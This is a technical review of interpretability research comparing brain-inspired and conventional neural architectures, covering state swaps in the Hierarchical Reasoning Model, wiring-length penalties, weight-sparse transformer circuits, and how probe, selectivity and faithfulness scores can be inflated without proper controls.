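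Swapping states between puzzles had the opposite effect in mazes. Swapping in the low-level state from another maze lowered the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points from the fifth segment onward. Swapping in the high-level state had little effect until the last segment, when it lowered the share by 26 points. Rodrigues and Kang concluded that the low-level state holds the route while the network is working on it.

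The zeroing results complicate this conclusion, because removing the high-level state did more damage than removing the low-level state on mazes too. The network can fill in a zeroed state from the maze, whereas a state swapped in from another maze supplies a wrong route. The swaps show that the low-level state can redirect the route, but not that the route is stored only there.

The size of the effect also depended on the score used. Zeroing the high-level state throughout removed about a third of the valid paths but changed accuracy on individual maze cells by only 0.8 points, because most cells are walls and open spaces that the network copies.

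So a part with the same name, in the same position, can have different effects on different tasks. Someone who tested only Sudoku might have dismissed the low-level state as scratch paper on every task. However, Rodrigues and Kang tested only one separately trained network for each task. Training runs can differ even on a single task, as they did for the two Continuous Thought Machines that read a sequence in opposite directions. Repeating the swaps on several networks per task would show how much of the difference comes from the task.

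### Is the slow part more global?

A planner should consider the whole puzzle, while a part that works out details could concentrate on one area at a time. Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, tested this by adding noise to the state at one cell and measuring where other activity changed:

Locality = change within the cell's neighbourhood / total change

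For Sudoku, the neighbourhood is the cell's 3 × 3 box. If a disturbance causes 10 units of change and 4 of them are in the box, locality is 0.4. A change spread evenly over the grid would score 0.111, because a box contains one ninth of the cells.

They tested HRM and the Tiny Recursive Model on Sudoku, mazes and ARC-AGI, with 30 to 50 examples for each pairing of model and task. The high-level state's supposed role suggests that its changes should be less local than the low-level state's, but they were at least as local in all six pairings. The high-level and low-level scores were nearly equal for HRM on Sudoku (0.374 and 0.371) and differed widely for the Tiny Recursive Model on mazes (0.580 and 0.032). The Tiny Recursive Model, which showed the larger difference, has only one network, and its designer had dropped the biological argument.

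The result depends on the method. Miyanishi and Morimura also calculated how the states respond to very small changes and how much of each response stays in the same cell. By this measure, HRM's low-level state was more local than its high-level state on both mazes (0.331 against 0.225) and Sudoku (0.289 against 0.205), as the designers would expect. The two methods differ in the size of the disturbance and in what counts as local, and either difference could explain the disagreement. The researchers give more weight to the larger disturbances because they come closer to testing what the network does when something actually changes. They also found that local changes can spread widely over repeated cycles, so a state that is local in one update can be global over a whole run.

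### Readable information may go unused

Rodrigues and Kang next trained probes to read facts about each puzzle from HRM's states. In the last segment, probes on the high-level state were about 88% accurate at predicting whether a digit broke a row, column or box rule, and 95.7% accurate at predicting whether a maze route was valid. Probes on the low-level state did nearly as well, so probing gave little sign of the different roles that the swaps had revealed.

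Some of these accuracies are less impressive than they look. By the last segment, about 93% of maze routes were valid, so a probe that always answered "valid" would have scored about 93%, slightly more than the low-level probe's 92.1%. After the first segment, only about a quarter of routes were valid, so always answering "invalid" would have scored about 75%, compared with the high-level probe's 84.6%. The high-level probe's accuracy rose over the run, but its lead over a constant answer shrank from about 9 points to 3. The rise is therefore poor evidence for the researchers' view that such information becomes more accessible as HRM works.

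To find out whether HRM uses what the probes read, they removed each probe's direction from the state:

z ← z − (z · w) w

Here w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. If z is (3, 4) and w is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4), so the part of z along w is removed and the rest stays the same. On both Sudoku and mazes, removing the probe's direction affected HRM's answers about as little as removing a random direction. A probe can therefore read a fact from a direction that has little effect on the network's answers.

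HRM may still use the fact. Its state has 512 dimensions per cell, and removing one direction could leave the same information readable along others. Consistent with this, when the researchers retrained the same Sudoku probe from different starting points, its directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.71, where 1 would mean identical. For some maze facts, including whether a cell is a junction or a dead end, the similarity on the high-level state was below 0.1. A stronger test would keep removing directions until no new probe could read the fact.

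### Top features against random features

Sparse autoencoders are another way to look for meaningful parts of a model. Rodrigues and Kang trained them on HRM's activity, then compared the damage from removing the 50 most active features with the damage from removing 50 random ones. If HRM relied mainly on a few prominent features, removing the most active ones should have done much more damage.

| Task | Top 50 features removed | Random 50 features removed |
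|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, correct cells | −3.63 | −3.42 |
| Maze, valid paths | −2.99 | −3.35 |
| ARC-AGI-2, correct colours | +1.27 | +1.28 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. On Sudoku, removing the top 16 features did more damage (−3.08 against −2.13), but the difference disappeared with larger sets. The researchers concluded that HRM spreads its computation across its states instead of relying on a small set of features.

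The autoencoder's reconstruction error may explain much of this result. To remove features, the researchers converted the state into features, set some to zero, and converted the rest back. An autoencoder never reconstructs a state perfectly, so this process can do damage even when no features are removed. Both figures include any such damage because the researchers compared both conditions with the untouched network.

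Other results make this explanation plausible. Of the 2,048 features in the Sudoku autoencoder, 704 never activated and another 1,095 activated less than 0.1% of the time. If the random sets came from the whole list, a typical set of 50 would contain only about six features active more often than that. It is hard to see why removing such a set would do as much harm as removing the 50 most active features, unless most of the harm came from the reconstruction. Removing 32 features also lowered the score by about 12 points, while removing 50 lowered it by less than 4, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the damage came mainly from lost features.

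Rodrigues and Kang tested whether HRM's computation is spread out because of how it is trained. HRM normally learns from only the last update of each state in a segment, so they trained one network this way and another that learned from every update. In the second network, removing the top features lowered performance by 29.64 points and removing random ones lowered it by 29.63. They took this as evidence that the training shortcut does not cause the spread-out computation. But the two figures would also be nearly equal if the autoencoder's reconstruction did almost all the damage. Measuring the loss from passing the state through the autoencoder with nothing removed, and subtracting it from both figures, would help separate the two explanations.

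They also found no feature in the Sudoku autoencoder that clearly represented a single fact. A feature counted only if its correlation with its best-matching fact was more than twice its correlation with any other. This standard is hard to meet for broken rules, because the probe directions for row, column and box violations were almost the same. A feature that cleanly signalled "this digit breaks a rule" would match all three kinds of violation and fail the test.

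### The tests that the baselines did not get

Rodrigues and Kang compared HRM with conventional networks only on performance. They ran the interventions, probes and autoencoders on HRM alone, so their study cannot show whether HRM is easier or harder to interpret than a recurrent transformer of the same size. The transformer might also contain readable facts that it does not use and features that are no more important than random ones. Miyanishi and Morimura applied one measure to both HRM and the Tiny Recursive Model, but the latter is a simplified HRM rather than a conventional baseline, and they did not match the two for accuracy.

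The best argument for HRM's design is that it gives researchers two separate states to study. On Sudoku, they could replace the state that holds the answer without changing the one that holds intermediate work, and they didn't first have to find either within a larger set of activations. Rodrigues and Kang suggest that the hierarchy is useful for interpretability even though it does not clearly improve performance. But the same swaps are possible in the Tiny Recursive Model, so the benefit may come from having two separate states rather than from anything specific to brains.

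To compare HRM directly with a conventional network, researchers could take the recurrent transformer that has already been trained and swap its single state between Sudokus. They could then swap only half of the state's 512 numbers per cell, choosing the half with probes or at random. If none of these splits separated the answer from the working memory as cleanly as HRM's two states do, HRM would have a measurable advantage over a conventional network that solves about as many puzzles.

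## Does brain-like wiring make circuits smaller or easier to find?

Restricting a network's connections can make its circuits much smaller, but the best evidence comes from sparse wiring in general rather than brain-like wiring. Brain-inspired modular training (BIMT), which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, penalizes long connections. It produces very clear diagrams of small networks, but the one study that scored its circuits found a modest advantage over an ordinary sparsity penalty and almost no reduction in search time. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers provide a better comparison with conventional networks, although follow-up work in 2026 showed that a small circuit may not be the one the network uses.

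### Charging for wire

BIMT lays out each layer of neurons as a row. In the simplest version, the length of a connection between neuron j in one row and neuron k in the next is:

d = A · |xⱼ − xₖ| + y

Here xⱼ and xₖ are the neurons' positions along their rows, y is the gap between rows, and A sets how much sideways distance counts. Training then minimises:

Loss = prediction error + λ · Σ d · |w|

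The sum runs over all connections, w is a connection's weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A similar penalty applies to each neuron's bias, the constant it adds to its inputs. With A = 0, all connections have the same length, and the formula reduces to the L1 penalty, a standard way to make networks sparse. A network trained with the L1 penalty is therefore the natural baseline for testing whether distance matters.

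Gradual weight changes can weaken a long connection but cannot move a neuron. Every 200 training steps, BIMT therefore takes the most strongly connected neurons in each layer and swaps each with another neuron in that layer if this lowers the total wiring penalty.

For example, suppose two inputs sit at positions 0 and 1, directly below two hidden neurons. The left input connects to the right hidden neuron with a weight of 3, and the right input connects to the left hidden neuron with a weight of 2. With A = 1 and y = 0.5, each connection has a length of 1.5, so the cost is 1.5 × 3 + 1.5 × 2 = 7.5. Swapping the hidden neurons makes both connections vertical, with a length of 0.5, and the cost falls to 2.5. If both hidden neurons feed one output midway between them, the cost of their outgoing connections stays the same. The L1 penalty on the two input connections is 5 before and after the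 swap.

Neurons keep all their connections when they move, so a swap doesn't change what the network computes. A swap at the end of training would improve only the drawing of the network. Earlier swaps can affect the trained network, because they change how heavily training penalizes each connection.

### What the drawings show

Liu and colleagues tried BIMT on eight small tasks. The networks learned three sets of formulas, separated two crescent-shaped groups of points, added numbers modulo 59, combined permutations of four objects, solved a simple regression problem with a two-layer transformer, and classified handwritten digits.

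The evidence is mostly drawings of the trained networks. In one formula task, the first output depends on two of the four inputs and the second output on the other two. The drawing shows the network split into two separate halves, one for each output. This is a reasonable check because the researchers knew the correct structure in advance.

The drawings include every connection, but the thickness of each line depends on the connection's weight, and the thinnest lines are invisible, so important connections could be hidden. A 2026 note from Transformer Circuits Thread, an online publication on interpretability, reports that helpful connections in a transformer were found across the whole range of strengths. BIMT's penalty may make strength a better guide to importance in its own networks, but ablation is a safer way to identify important connections.

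Where the researchers did go beyond the drawings, the results were less simple. The network for modular addition seemed to have three parallel parts, and removing any one cut accuracy from 100% to 34% or less. Liu and colleagues compared this to majority voting, but it seems more likely that each part supplies evidence the others lack, because a majority vote among three good voters should usually survive the loss of one.

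The permutation network had nine active neurons in its input layer, which seemed to match a theory that represents each permutation as a 3 × 3 matrix, which has nine entries. The researchers tested whether the neurons' values were a linear recombination of those matrices. The best fit left 56% of the squared values unexplained, so the match in number did not mean that the network had learned the matrices in any simple form.

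BIMT lowered accuracy on digit classification from 98.5% to 98.0% and left it at 100% on three other classification tasks. Prediction error rose about eightfold on one formula task and elevenfold on another, though it remained small.

Liu and colleagues compared BIMT with an L1 penalty on another regression problem. They judged BIMT's drawing the simplest, and described the L1 network as neither modular nor as sparse as it could be. They also measured how much the error rose as they deleted the weakest weights, and found that BIMT and a version without swaps did best, ahead of L1 alone. On this problem, penalizing distance as well as weight worked better than penalizing weight alone, and the swaps mainly improved the drawing.

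The drawings also vary from run to run. On modular addition, adding noise with a standard deviation of one millionth to the initial weights produced a noticeably different network, although it was still tree-like.

### Scoring the circuits

*Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) used numerical measures instead of the drawings. Nainani trained a digit classifier in five ways, then searched each network for circuits that detect circles and straight lines. To find the circle circuit, he ran a network on a 3 and on an 8, then copied one neuron's activity from the run on the 8 into the run on the 3. If this moved the output closer to the output for the 8, the neuron was a candidate for the circuit. An automated search repeated this test for every neuron.

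In the table, the output gap is the difference between the circuit's output and the full network's, so lower is better. The next columns give the share of possible connections that remain in the circuit.

| Training | Gap, circles | Gap, lines | Connections, circles | Connections, lines | Search time, circles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 | 7.12 | 13.7% | 13.7% | 95.4 s |
| L1 | 2.34 | 1.38 | 4.5% | 4.4% | 94.3 s |
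| L1 and swaps | 1.95 | 1.69 | 3.7% | 4.2% | 94.8 s |
| L1 and distance | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.8% | 1.9% | 94.3 s |
| BIMT (all three) | 1.27 | 1.33 | 1.4% | 1.6% | 93.8 s |

The L1 penalty produced most of the improvement in the output gap. BIMT did better than L1 for circles, but the two were practically tied for lines. BIMT's circuits had about a third as many connections as the L1 circuits, mostly because of the distance penalty rather than the swaps.

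However, the whole BIMT network was sparser, as Nainani notes, so its circuits would tend to have fewer connections even if they were no better organised. A fairer test would strengthen the L1 penalty until both networks had the same number of connections. The output gap also depends on the overall size of a network's outputs, which the penalties may have changed.

BIMT cut search time by less than 2% compared with L1, although Nainani concluded that it makes circuit discovery significantly more efficient. A small saving is to be expected, because the search visits every neuron however few connections it has. BIMT's swaps also made training much slower and required almost 1.5 times as much memory. The study used only one trained network of each kind, so its error margins cover variation between samples of images but not the variation between training runs that Liu and colleagues had observed.

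### Separate wiring without separate jobs

Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested whether neurons that form two separate clusters in a wiring diagram also do different things. They built networks from two modules of 100 neurons and gave each module a different handwritten digit. The network had to output one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if not. The modules could divide this work almost perfectly if each recognised its own digit and passed on a single bit for whether it was odd or even.

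The researchers varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that were present. A common score for structural modularity, Q, compares the number of connections inside modules with the number expected by chance. For these networks it is:

Q = ½ · (1 − p) / (1 + p)

Q is at most 0.5 here, when the modules are completely separate. If p is 0.1, the network has 1,000 of the 10,000 possible connections between the modules in each direction, and Q is ½ × 0.9 / 1.1, or about 0.41. A drawing of this network would show two distinct clusters.

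But the clusters did not have distinct functions. On two of the researchers' three measures, specialisation began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49, which means fewer than 100 connections in each direction. One measure tested how well a small readout could learn to identify each digit from a module's output. The other tested how similar a module's activity remained when only one of the two digits changed. The third measure, based on which weights the network needed for each digit, rose more gradually but stayed low until Q reached about 0.4.

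Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, varied more of the conditions:

| Condition | Effect on specialisation |
|---|---|
| Fewer neurons or fewer connections between modules | Increased it, by an amount that depended on the design |
| The two digits often the same | Reduced it |
| Both modules receive both digits | Reduced it, and made module size the main factor |
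| A narrow bottleneck before the output | Increased it |
| One shared output instead of competing outputs | Increased it |

A straightforward explanation for the third row is that when both modules receive both digits, dividing the work has little benefit until each module is too small to recognise both.

Specialisation also changed over time, so a label such as "left digit" could be accurate for a module at one time step but not the next. When the modules exchanged information through many connections, their specialisation dropped immediately. If only one digit was visible, both modules began to specialise in it.

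In these experiments, the researchers fixed the modules before training. BIMT lets clusters form as the network learns, so they may match the task more closely. But someone who sees clusters in a BIMT drawing, or in Dragon Hatchling's connections, still has to test what they do. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports that forcing weights into clusters lowered accuracy without giving the clusters meaningful roles. When groups of neurons competed for inputs instead, their activity became associated with particular classes and accuracy stayed close to normal.

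### Circuit size at matched loss

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, by Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, isolates one brain-like property, sparse wiring, though it does not present its networks as models of the brain. The researchers trained transformers on Python code, and after every update they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They started with a dense network and gradually kept fewer weights. The sparsest models had only about 1 nonzero weight in 1,000.

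To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing some code. One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it:

1. Divide the network into nodes, which are individual neurons, attention channels, and the points where layers read and write information.
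2. Give each node an on/off switch. Switching a node off fixes its activity at its average over the training data.
3. Adjust the switches to make both the task error and the number of active nodes small.
4. Keep the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15. This corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.15), or about 86%, for the correct answer.
5. Count the circuit's edges, which are the nonzero weights between its remaining nodes.

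The 16-fold difference in circuit size between the sparse and dense models comes from this edge count. The count supports a comparison much better than a drawing does, because the two models predict code about equally well, their circuits do the tasks equally well, and the researchers scored both with the same procedure. They also ran the opposite test. When they removed a circuit and left the rest of the network intact, performance on the task fell sharply.

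A circuit with few edges can still be hard to understand, so the researchers spent about a day examining each of three circuits that looked simple. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head carries that information to the end of the quoted text.

The circuit for closing nested lists provides a stronger test. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake. The mistake occurred in both the circuit and the complete network, and also in dense models of similar ability. An incorrect explanation of the circuit would have been much less likely to predict this error.

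In this comparison, the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Making a model sparser shrank its circuits but worsened its predictions, while making it larger helped with both. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November review, still describes this as a challenge. Circuits for the harder tasks also contained nodes with several roles.

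The study also doesn't test whether a brain-like layout has any benefit beyond that of sparsity. It includes no model trained with a larger penalty on longer connections, and none with fixed layers like those of the worm-inspired controller. Nobody seems to have compared BIMT with a plain weight-sparse network that has the same number of connections and performs equally well.

### Are the small circuits real?

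Measuring circuit size by counting edges favours sparse networks. If 20 nodes in one layer feed 20 nodes in the next, a dense circuit has 400 edges between them. If only one weight in ten is nonzero, the sparse circuit has about 40 edges but the same number of nodes. Fewer edges make a circuit easier to trace, but an analyst still has to work out what each node represents.

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, found this pattern in image transformers. She removed 70% or 90% of the weights from trained networks and retrained them to recover accuracy. At 70%, the networks scored twice as high on how cleanly their weights divide into clusters. The circuits for recognising individual classes contained about a third as many weights at 70% and a ninth as many at 90%. But when the circuits matched their own networks' behaviour equally well, those from the pruned networks had slightly more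 nodes than those from the dense network, by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points on a base of 15%. Retraining a dense network without pruning it accounted for some of this increase.

Zhang's networks learned with all their weights and lost most of them later, whereas OpenAI's became sparse during training and ended up much sparser. Either difference could explain why only OpenAI's seemed to develop simpler circuits. Drori (2026) provides some evidence that this advantage isn't just a result of measuring circuit size in edges. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, he trained his own weight-sparse language models and counted nodes instead. The sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of three tasks. On the third, choosing between a period and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin.

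Drori then showed that the search can find circuits that the network doesn't use. He invented a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The equivalent real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. Training would not have taught the network the nonsense rule, so the search must have assembled this circuit from parts that do other things.

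Another test used sentences with two names, in which the correct pronoun refers to the first person. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one man and one woman. On these, a circuit can succeed by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The second rule fails on sentences with two men or two women. The full network gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% on those sentences, but many of the 77 circuits that met the performance target gave it a probability near zero, so they evidently used the second rule.

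Drori set deleted nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average activity. He acknowledges that their choice may produce more faithful circuits, and he blames the search procedure, not sparse training itself. But the sparse and dense circuit sizes both depend on such a search, so the 16-fold difference needs to be measured again with a method that rejects false circuits.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports tests of 16 circuits that predict words in simple stories. When each circuit had 20 neurons, 14 of them reproduced at least 95% of the full model's probability for the correct word. Removing a circuit from the model typically cut that probability to about 12% of its original value. As a control, removing 11 random neurons in the example used as a reference changed the probability by about 0.2%. This shows that the chosen neurons matter, but a circuit could pass both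 the reproduction and removal tests and still fail on new kinds of sentences.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied individual weights instead of searching for circuits. They had a language model describe when each weight matters, then tested the description by removing the weight and restoring it selectively. A description passed if restoring the weight where the description applied repaired at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else repaired at most 25%.

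Their cleanest comparison is between a sparse and a dense model with the same architecture. On the text used to write the descriptions, 21.4% of the sampled nonzero weights passed in the sparse model and 13.2% in the dense one. Under a stricter test on ten new samples of text, the figures fell to 9.6% and 1.5%. The sparse model's relative advantage was larger on the stricter test, but about nine in ten of its sampled nonzero weights still had no reliable short description.

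Because weight-sparse models need so much compute, their circuits would be more useful if they also helped explain dense models. Gao and colleagues made a start by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned translations between their activities. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark also changed the dense model's prediction. But Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found that whether two models appear to share a circuit can depend on the method. They compared a dense transformer with a 75% sparse one on simple logical proofs. The two seemed to rely on many of the same attention heads, but much of this overlap disappeared when they broke ties between equally important heads at random. The overlap between groups of connections was low, and sometimes close to chance.

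Sparse training may not be necessary to get smaller circuits. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) rewrites the weights of an already trained dense transformer in terms of sparse factors, without retraining the model from scratch. Zhang reports that this also produces smaller circuits at equal fidelity. Researchers who want to show that brain-like wiring helps should therefore include this method among their baselines.

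## Which interpretability scores can be compared across architectures, and what can inflate them?

Tests of prediction and intervention are the easiest to compare across architectures, because researchers can check whether an explanation predicts what any network will do next. Selectivity scores and raw probe accuracy are harder to compare because they depend on the range of each neuron's activity and the number of neurons. Untrained networks can score well on all of these measures, so a fair comparison uses the difference between each trained network's score and that of its untrained control.

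### Selectivity and overlap with labelled concepts

Selectivity is how much more strongly a unit responds to one concept than to others. The DeepMind researchers who deleted "cat neurons" from image classifiers measured it with an index:

Selectivity = (m_best − m_rest) / (m_best + m_rest)

Here m_best is the neuron's average activity for the class it responds to most, and m_rest is its average for all other classes. A neuron with averages of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.8, and one that responds equally to all classes scores 0.

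The formula only works if activity is never negative. That holds for ReLU neurons and spike counts, but the output of an LSTM cell lies between −1 and 1. A cell with averages of 0.5 and −0.4 would score 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 on a scale that is supposed to end at 1. Adding 1 to every activity to remove the negative values would give a score of 0.43, while adding 2 would give 0.22. None of these scores can sensibly be compared with a ReLU neuron's. The mutual information gap that favoured the worm-inspired controllers can be used with negative values, but each network had its own list of situations, which is a separate problem.

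Sparse activity also inflates the index. Suppose researchers show a network 100 images from each of ten classes, and one neuron is active for only one image. Its average activity is zero for the other nine classes, so it gets the maximum score of 1, although it may have responded to that image by chance. A neuron active for three images from three different classes would still score 0.64. This favours brain-inspired networks with sparse activity. Researchers can correct for this by shuffling the class labels among the images many times, recalculating the index each time, and comparing the original score with the shuffled ones. The neuron that responds to one image also scores 1 after every shuffle, so its original score is no higher than chance would produce.

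Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses pictures in which people have outlined and labelled objects, textures and colours. It compares those outlines with a map of where in the picture a unit is active:

Overlap = area in both / area in either

If a unit is active over 100 pixels, a dog covers 200, and 80 pixels are in both, the overlap is 80 of the 220 pixels covered in total, or 0.36. The method gives each unit the label with the highest overlap across the whole image collection. This works only if the right concept is among the labels and the unit's activity has a location in the image. Units in convolutional networks meet the second condition, but a steering neuron in the 19-neuron driving controller does not.

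The label with the best overlap can still describe a neuron poorly. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, tested labels by generating new images of the named concept and checking whether the neuron responded. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, images generated from Network Dissection's labels activated the neurons about 45% of the time, compared with 86% for labels from the researchers' own method. Their method discards labels that fail a similar test, which probably explains part of its lead.

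### Predicting how a unit will respond

Another approach is to ask people to predict a unit's behaviour. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), participants saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least. They then chose which of two new images would activate the unit more. The score is the share of correct choices, and guessing gives 50%.

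The researchers tested 84 randomly chosen units in each of nine vision networks and had 30 people judge each unit. When the examples were real photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks. The newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old.

The 80% came from an easy version of the test, in which the new images were also the most extreme in the collection. When the researchers drew them from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activity, scores dropped sharply, and with computer-generated examples in place of photographs, they fell almost to chance. People had learned to recognise what activates a unit most strongly, which is much less than understanding its ordinary behaviour. Zimmermann and colleagues also found no meaningful relationship between how sparsely a unit was active and how easily people could predict it. Sparse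 activity alone does not make a unit easy to predict, although all nine networks were conventional and a much sparser brain-inspired network might behave differently.

This score is easier to compare across architectures than selectivity, because it depends only on which of two images produces more activity. Doubling a unit's activity or adding a constant to it does not change the score. The test assumes that meanings correspond to single units, which the researchers acknowledge. Random guessing is also too weak a control, because an untrained unit that responded to overall brightness would be easy to predict. Researchers should therefore run the same test on untrained copies of each network.

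Human tests are expensive. The researchers estimated that testing every unit in GoogLeNet would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), therefore replaced the participants with a model that judges how similar two images look. The predicted probability of a correct choice is:

p = σ(α · [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻) − s(q⁻, E⁺) + s(q⁻, E⁻)])

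E⁺ and E⁻ are the strongly and weakly activating examples, q⁺ and q⁻ are the two new images, and s is the average similarity between an image and a set of examples. The function σ converts the result into a probability, and α sets how confident the predictions are. The probability is high when each new image looks more like its own set of examples than like the other set.

Averaged over 20 such choices per unit, this score correlated with human results at 0.98 across networks and 0.80 across individual units. Noise in the human data would have limited the second figure to about 0.82 even for a perfect score. The researchers also used the score to predict which units would be easiest and hardest among those people had not yet seen. Results from 236 new participants confirmed the predictions.

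They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 vision networks and found that more accurate networks tended to have less interpretable units. A brain-inspired network could therefore score higher than a conventional one just because it is less accurate. Comparing networks with matched accuracy would prevent this.

For language models, prediction tests usually rely on descriptions that another model writes, as in Tigges and colleagues' study of neurons. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations* (2026) points out that the score then depends on the quality of the description as well as the interpretability of the unit. This problem is worse when comparing architectures, because a model that is good at describing words might be bad at describing a rhythm of spikes. The spiking network would then score lower even if its units were just as interpretable.

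Prediction tests also work for a whole network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives a formula for the usefulness of an explanation:

Utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

The ten-person test of the driving controllers measured only the first term, because nobody made predictions without the rules.

### What a probe can do on its own

A probe can succeed by memorising its training examples. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a way to detect this in 2019. Researchers train a second probe of the same kind on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary has a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. The network has no reason to represent these labels, so the probe can get them right only by learning them by heart. The corrected score is:

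Gap = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose researchers train a probe to identify nouns from a large network's activations, and it is right 97% of the time. For the control task, they give each word a fixed label chosen by coin toss. Of the 1,000 words in the test, 900 also appeared in the probe's training data. The network has thousands of neurons, whose activations contain enough detail for the probe to tell these words apart and memorise their labels, so it gets all 900 right. On the other 100 it does no better than chance and gets about 50 right. Its accuracy on the control task is therefore about 950 / 1,000 = 95%, only 2 percentage points below its accuracy on nouns.

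Suppose the same kind of probe, applied to a brain-inspired network with 20 neurons, identifies nouns with 88% accuracy but scores 58% on the control task, a gap of 30 points. The large network is then 9 points ahead on raw accuracy but 28 points behind once control accuracy is subtracted.

This probe is powerful enough to fit the random labels well, so the small gap is not evidence that the large network encodes less information about nouns. A simpler probe might do nearly as well on nouns and much worse on the random labels. When comparing architectures, researchers should therefore give their probes the same amount of training data and the same number of inputs, or report the gap for a range of probe sizes. They also need to adapt the control for tasks without words. For a pendulum, they could divide its angles and speeds into small ranges and give each range a random label.

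The control task does not correct for information that was already in the input. Many words are almost always nouns, so a probe could do well from the words alone. An untrained copy of the network is a better control for this. Neither control shows that the network uses the information, as the probes on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model illustrated.

### Testing an explanation by intervention

An explanation usually identifies some part of a network as responsible for a behaviour. Researchers can test this by disabling everything else. One common way to score the result is:

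Faithfulness = (P_part − P_none) / (P_all − P_none)

P_all is the intact network's performance, P_part is its performance with only the identified part working, and P_none is its performance with nothing working. If these are 90%, 82% and 10%, faithfulness is (82 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 0.9. The control is a random set of the same number of units. If it scored 0.7, the identified part would score only 0.2 higher.

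The score has a similar meaning in any architecture, but the effect of disabling a neuron depends on how active it normally is. Neurons in Dragon Hatchling are inactive most of the time, so zero is an ordinary value for them. If an LSTM cell's activity usually stays near 0.8, zero could be a value that the rest of the network has never received, and it might do damage of its own. Setting neurons to zero is therefore likely to favour sparse networks. Replacing each neuron's activity with its activity on another input, as in the swaps on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, is fairer. In recurrent networks, researchers also have to decide whether to intervene at one step or throughout, and the two gave very different results for the same model.

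Even perfect faithfulness may not single out one explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a network with an input X that is 0 or 1, two neurons A and B that both copy X, and an output that is 1 if either neuron is 1. Either neuron still produces the right output when the other is disabled, so "A does it", "B does it" and "both do it" all have perfect faithfulness. Choosing the smallest explanation still leaves a tie between A and B.

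More varied interventions can distinguish between these explanations. Suppose X is 1 and researchers force A to 0. If A were solely responsible, the output would change to 0. It stays at 1 because of B, which rules out "A does it". Forcing B to 0 instead rules out "B does it", so only "both do it" predicts both results. This matters for real networks with duplicate neurons, such as the worm-inspired controller for HalfCheetah. It also matters for circuit size at matched loss, because a search may find one of several sufficient circuits.

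An experiment outside AI shows that a component can appear specialised for a task when it isn't. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and games consoles. They disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time while it ran three video games, including Donkey Kong. Some transistors were essential for only one game, so by the usual logic of such experiments they would be classed as specialised for that game. But engineers know that the chip's transistors carry out small logical steps that aren't specific to any game.

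These transistors really were more important for Donkey Kong than randomly chosen ones, so comparing the two groups would not have revealed the mistake. The mistake came from testing only three games, a tiny sample of what the chip can do. Researchers who disable a neuron in a brain-inspired controller face the same risk if they test only one or two behaviours.

### High scores from untrained networks

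An explanation can look convincing even when the network has learned nothing. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones and recalculated their saliency maps. Some methods still produced plausible maps, because they mostly traced the edges in the image. Other methods passed the test, since their maps changed when the weights did. Randomizing the driving controller's weights in the same way would show how much its saliency maps depend on what it learned.

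*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes a similar effect in numerical scores rather than pictures. The tuned lens, which translates a transformer's intermediate activity into words, raised the interpretability scores of the model's components. But it also raised the scores of random matrices, so simply comparing the components' scores before and after would have greatly exaggerated the improvement.

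The dead salmon in the 2025 paper's title refers to a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests on pure noise will produce about 50 false discoveries.

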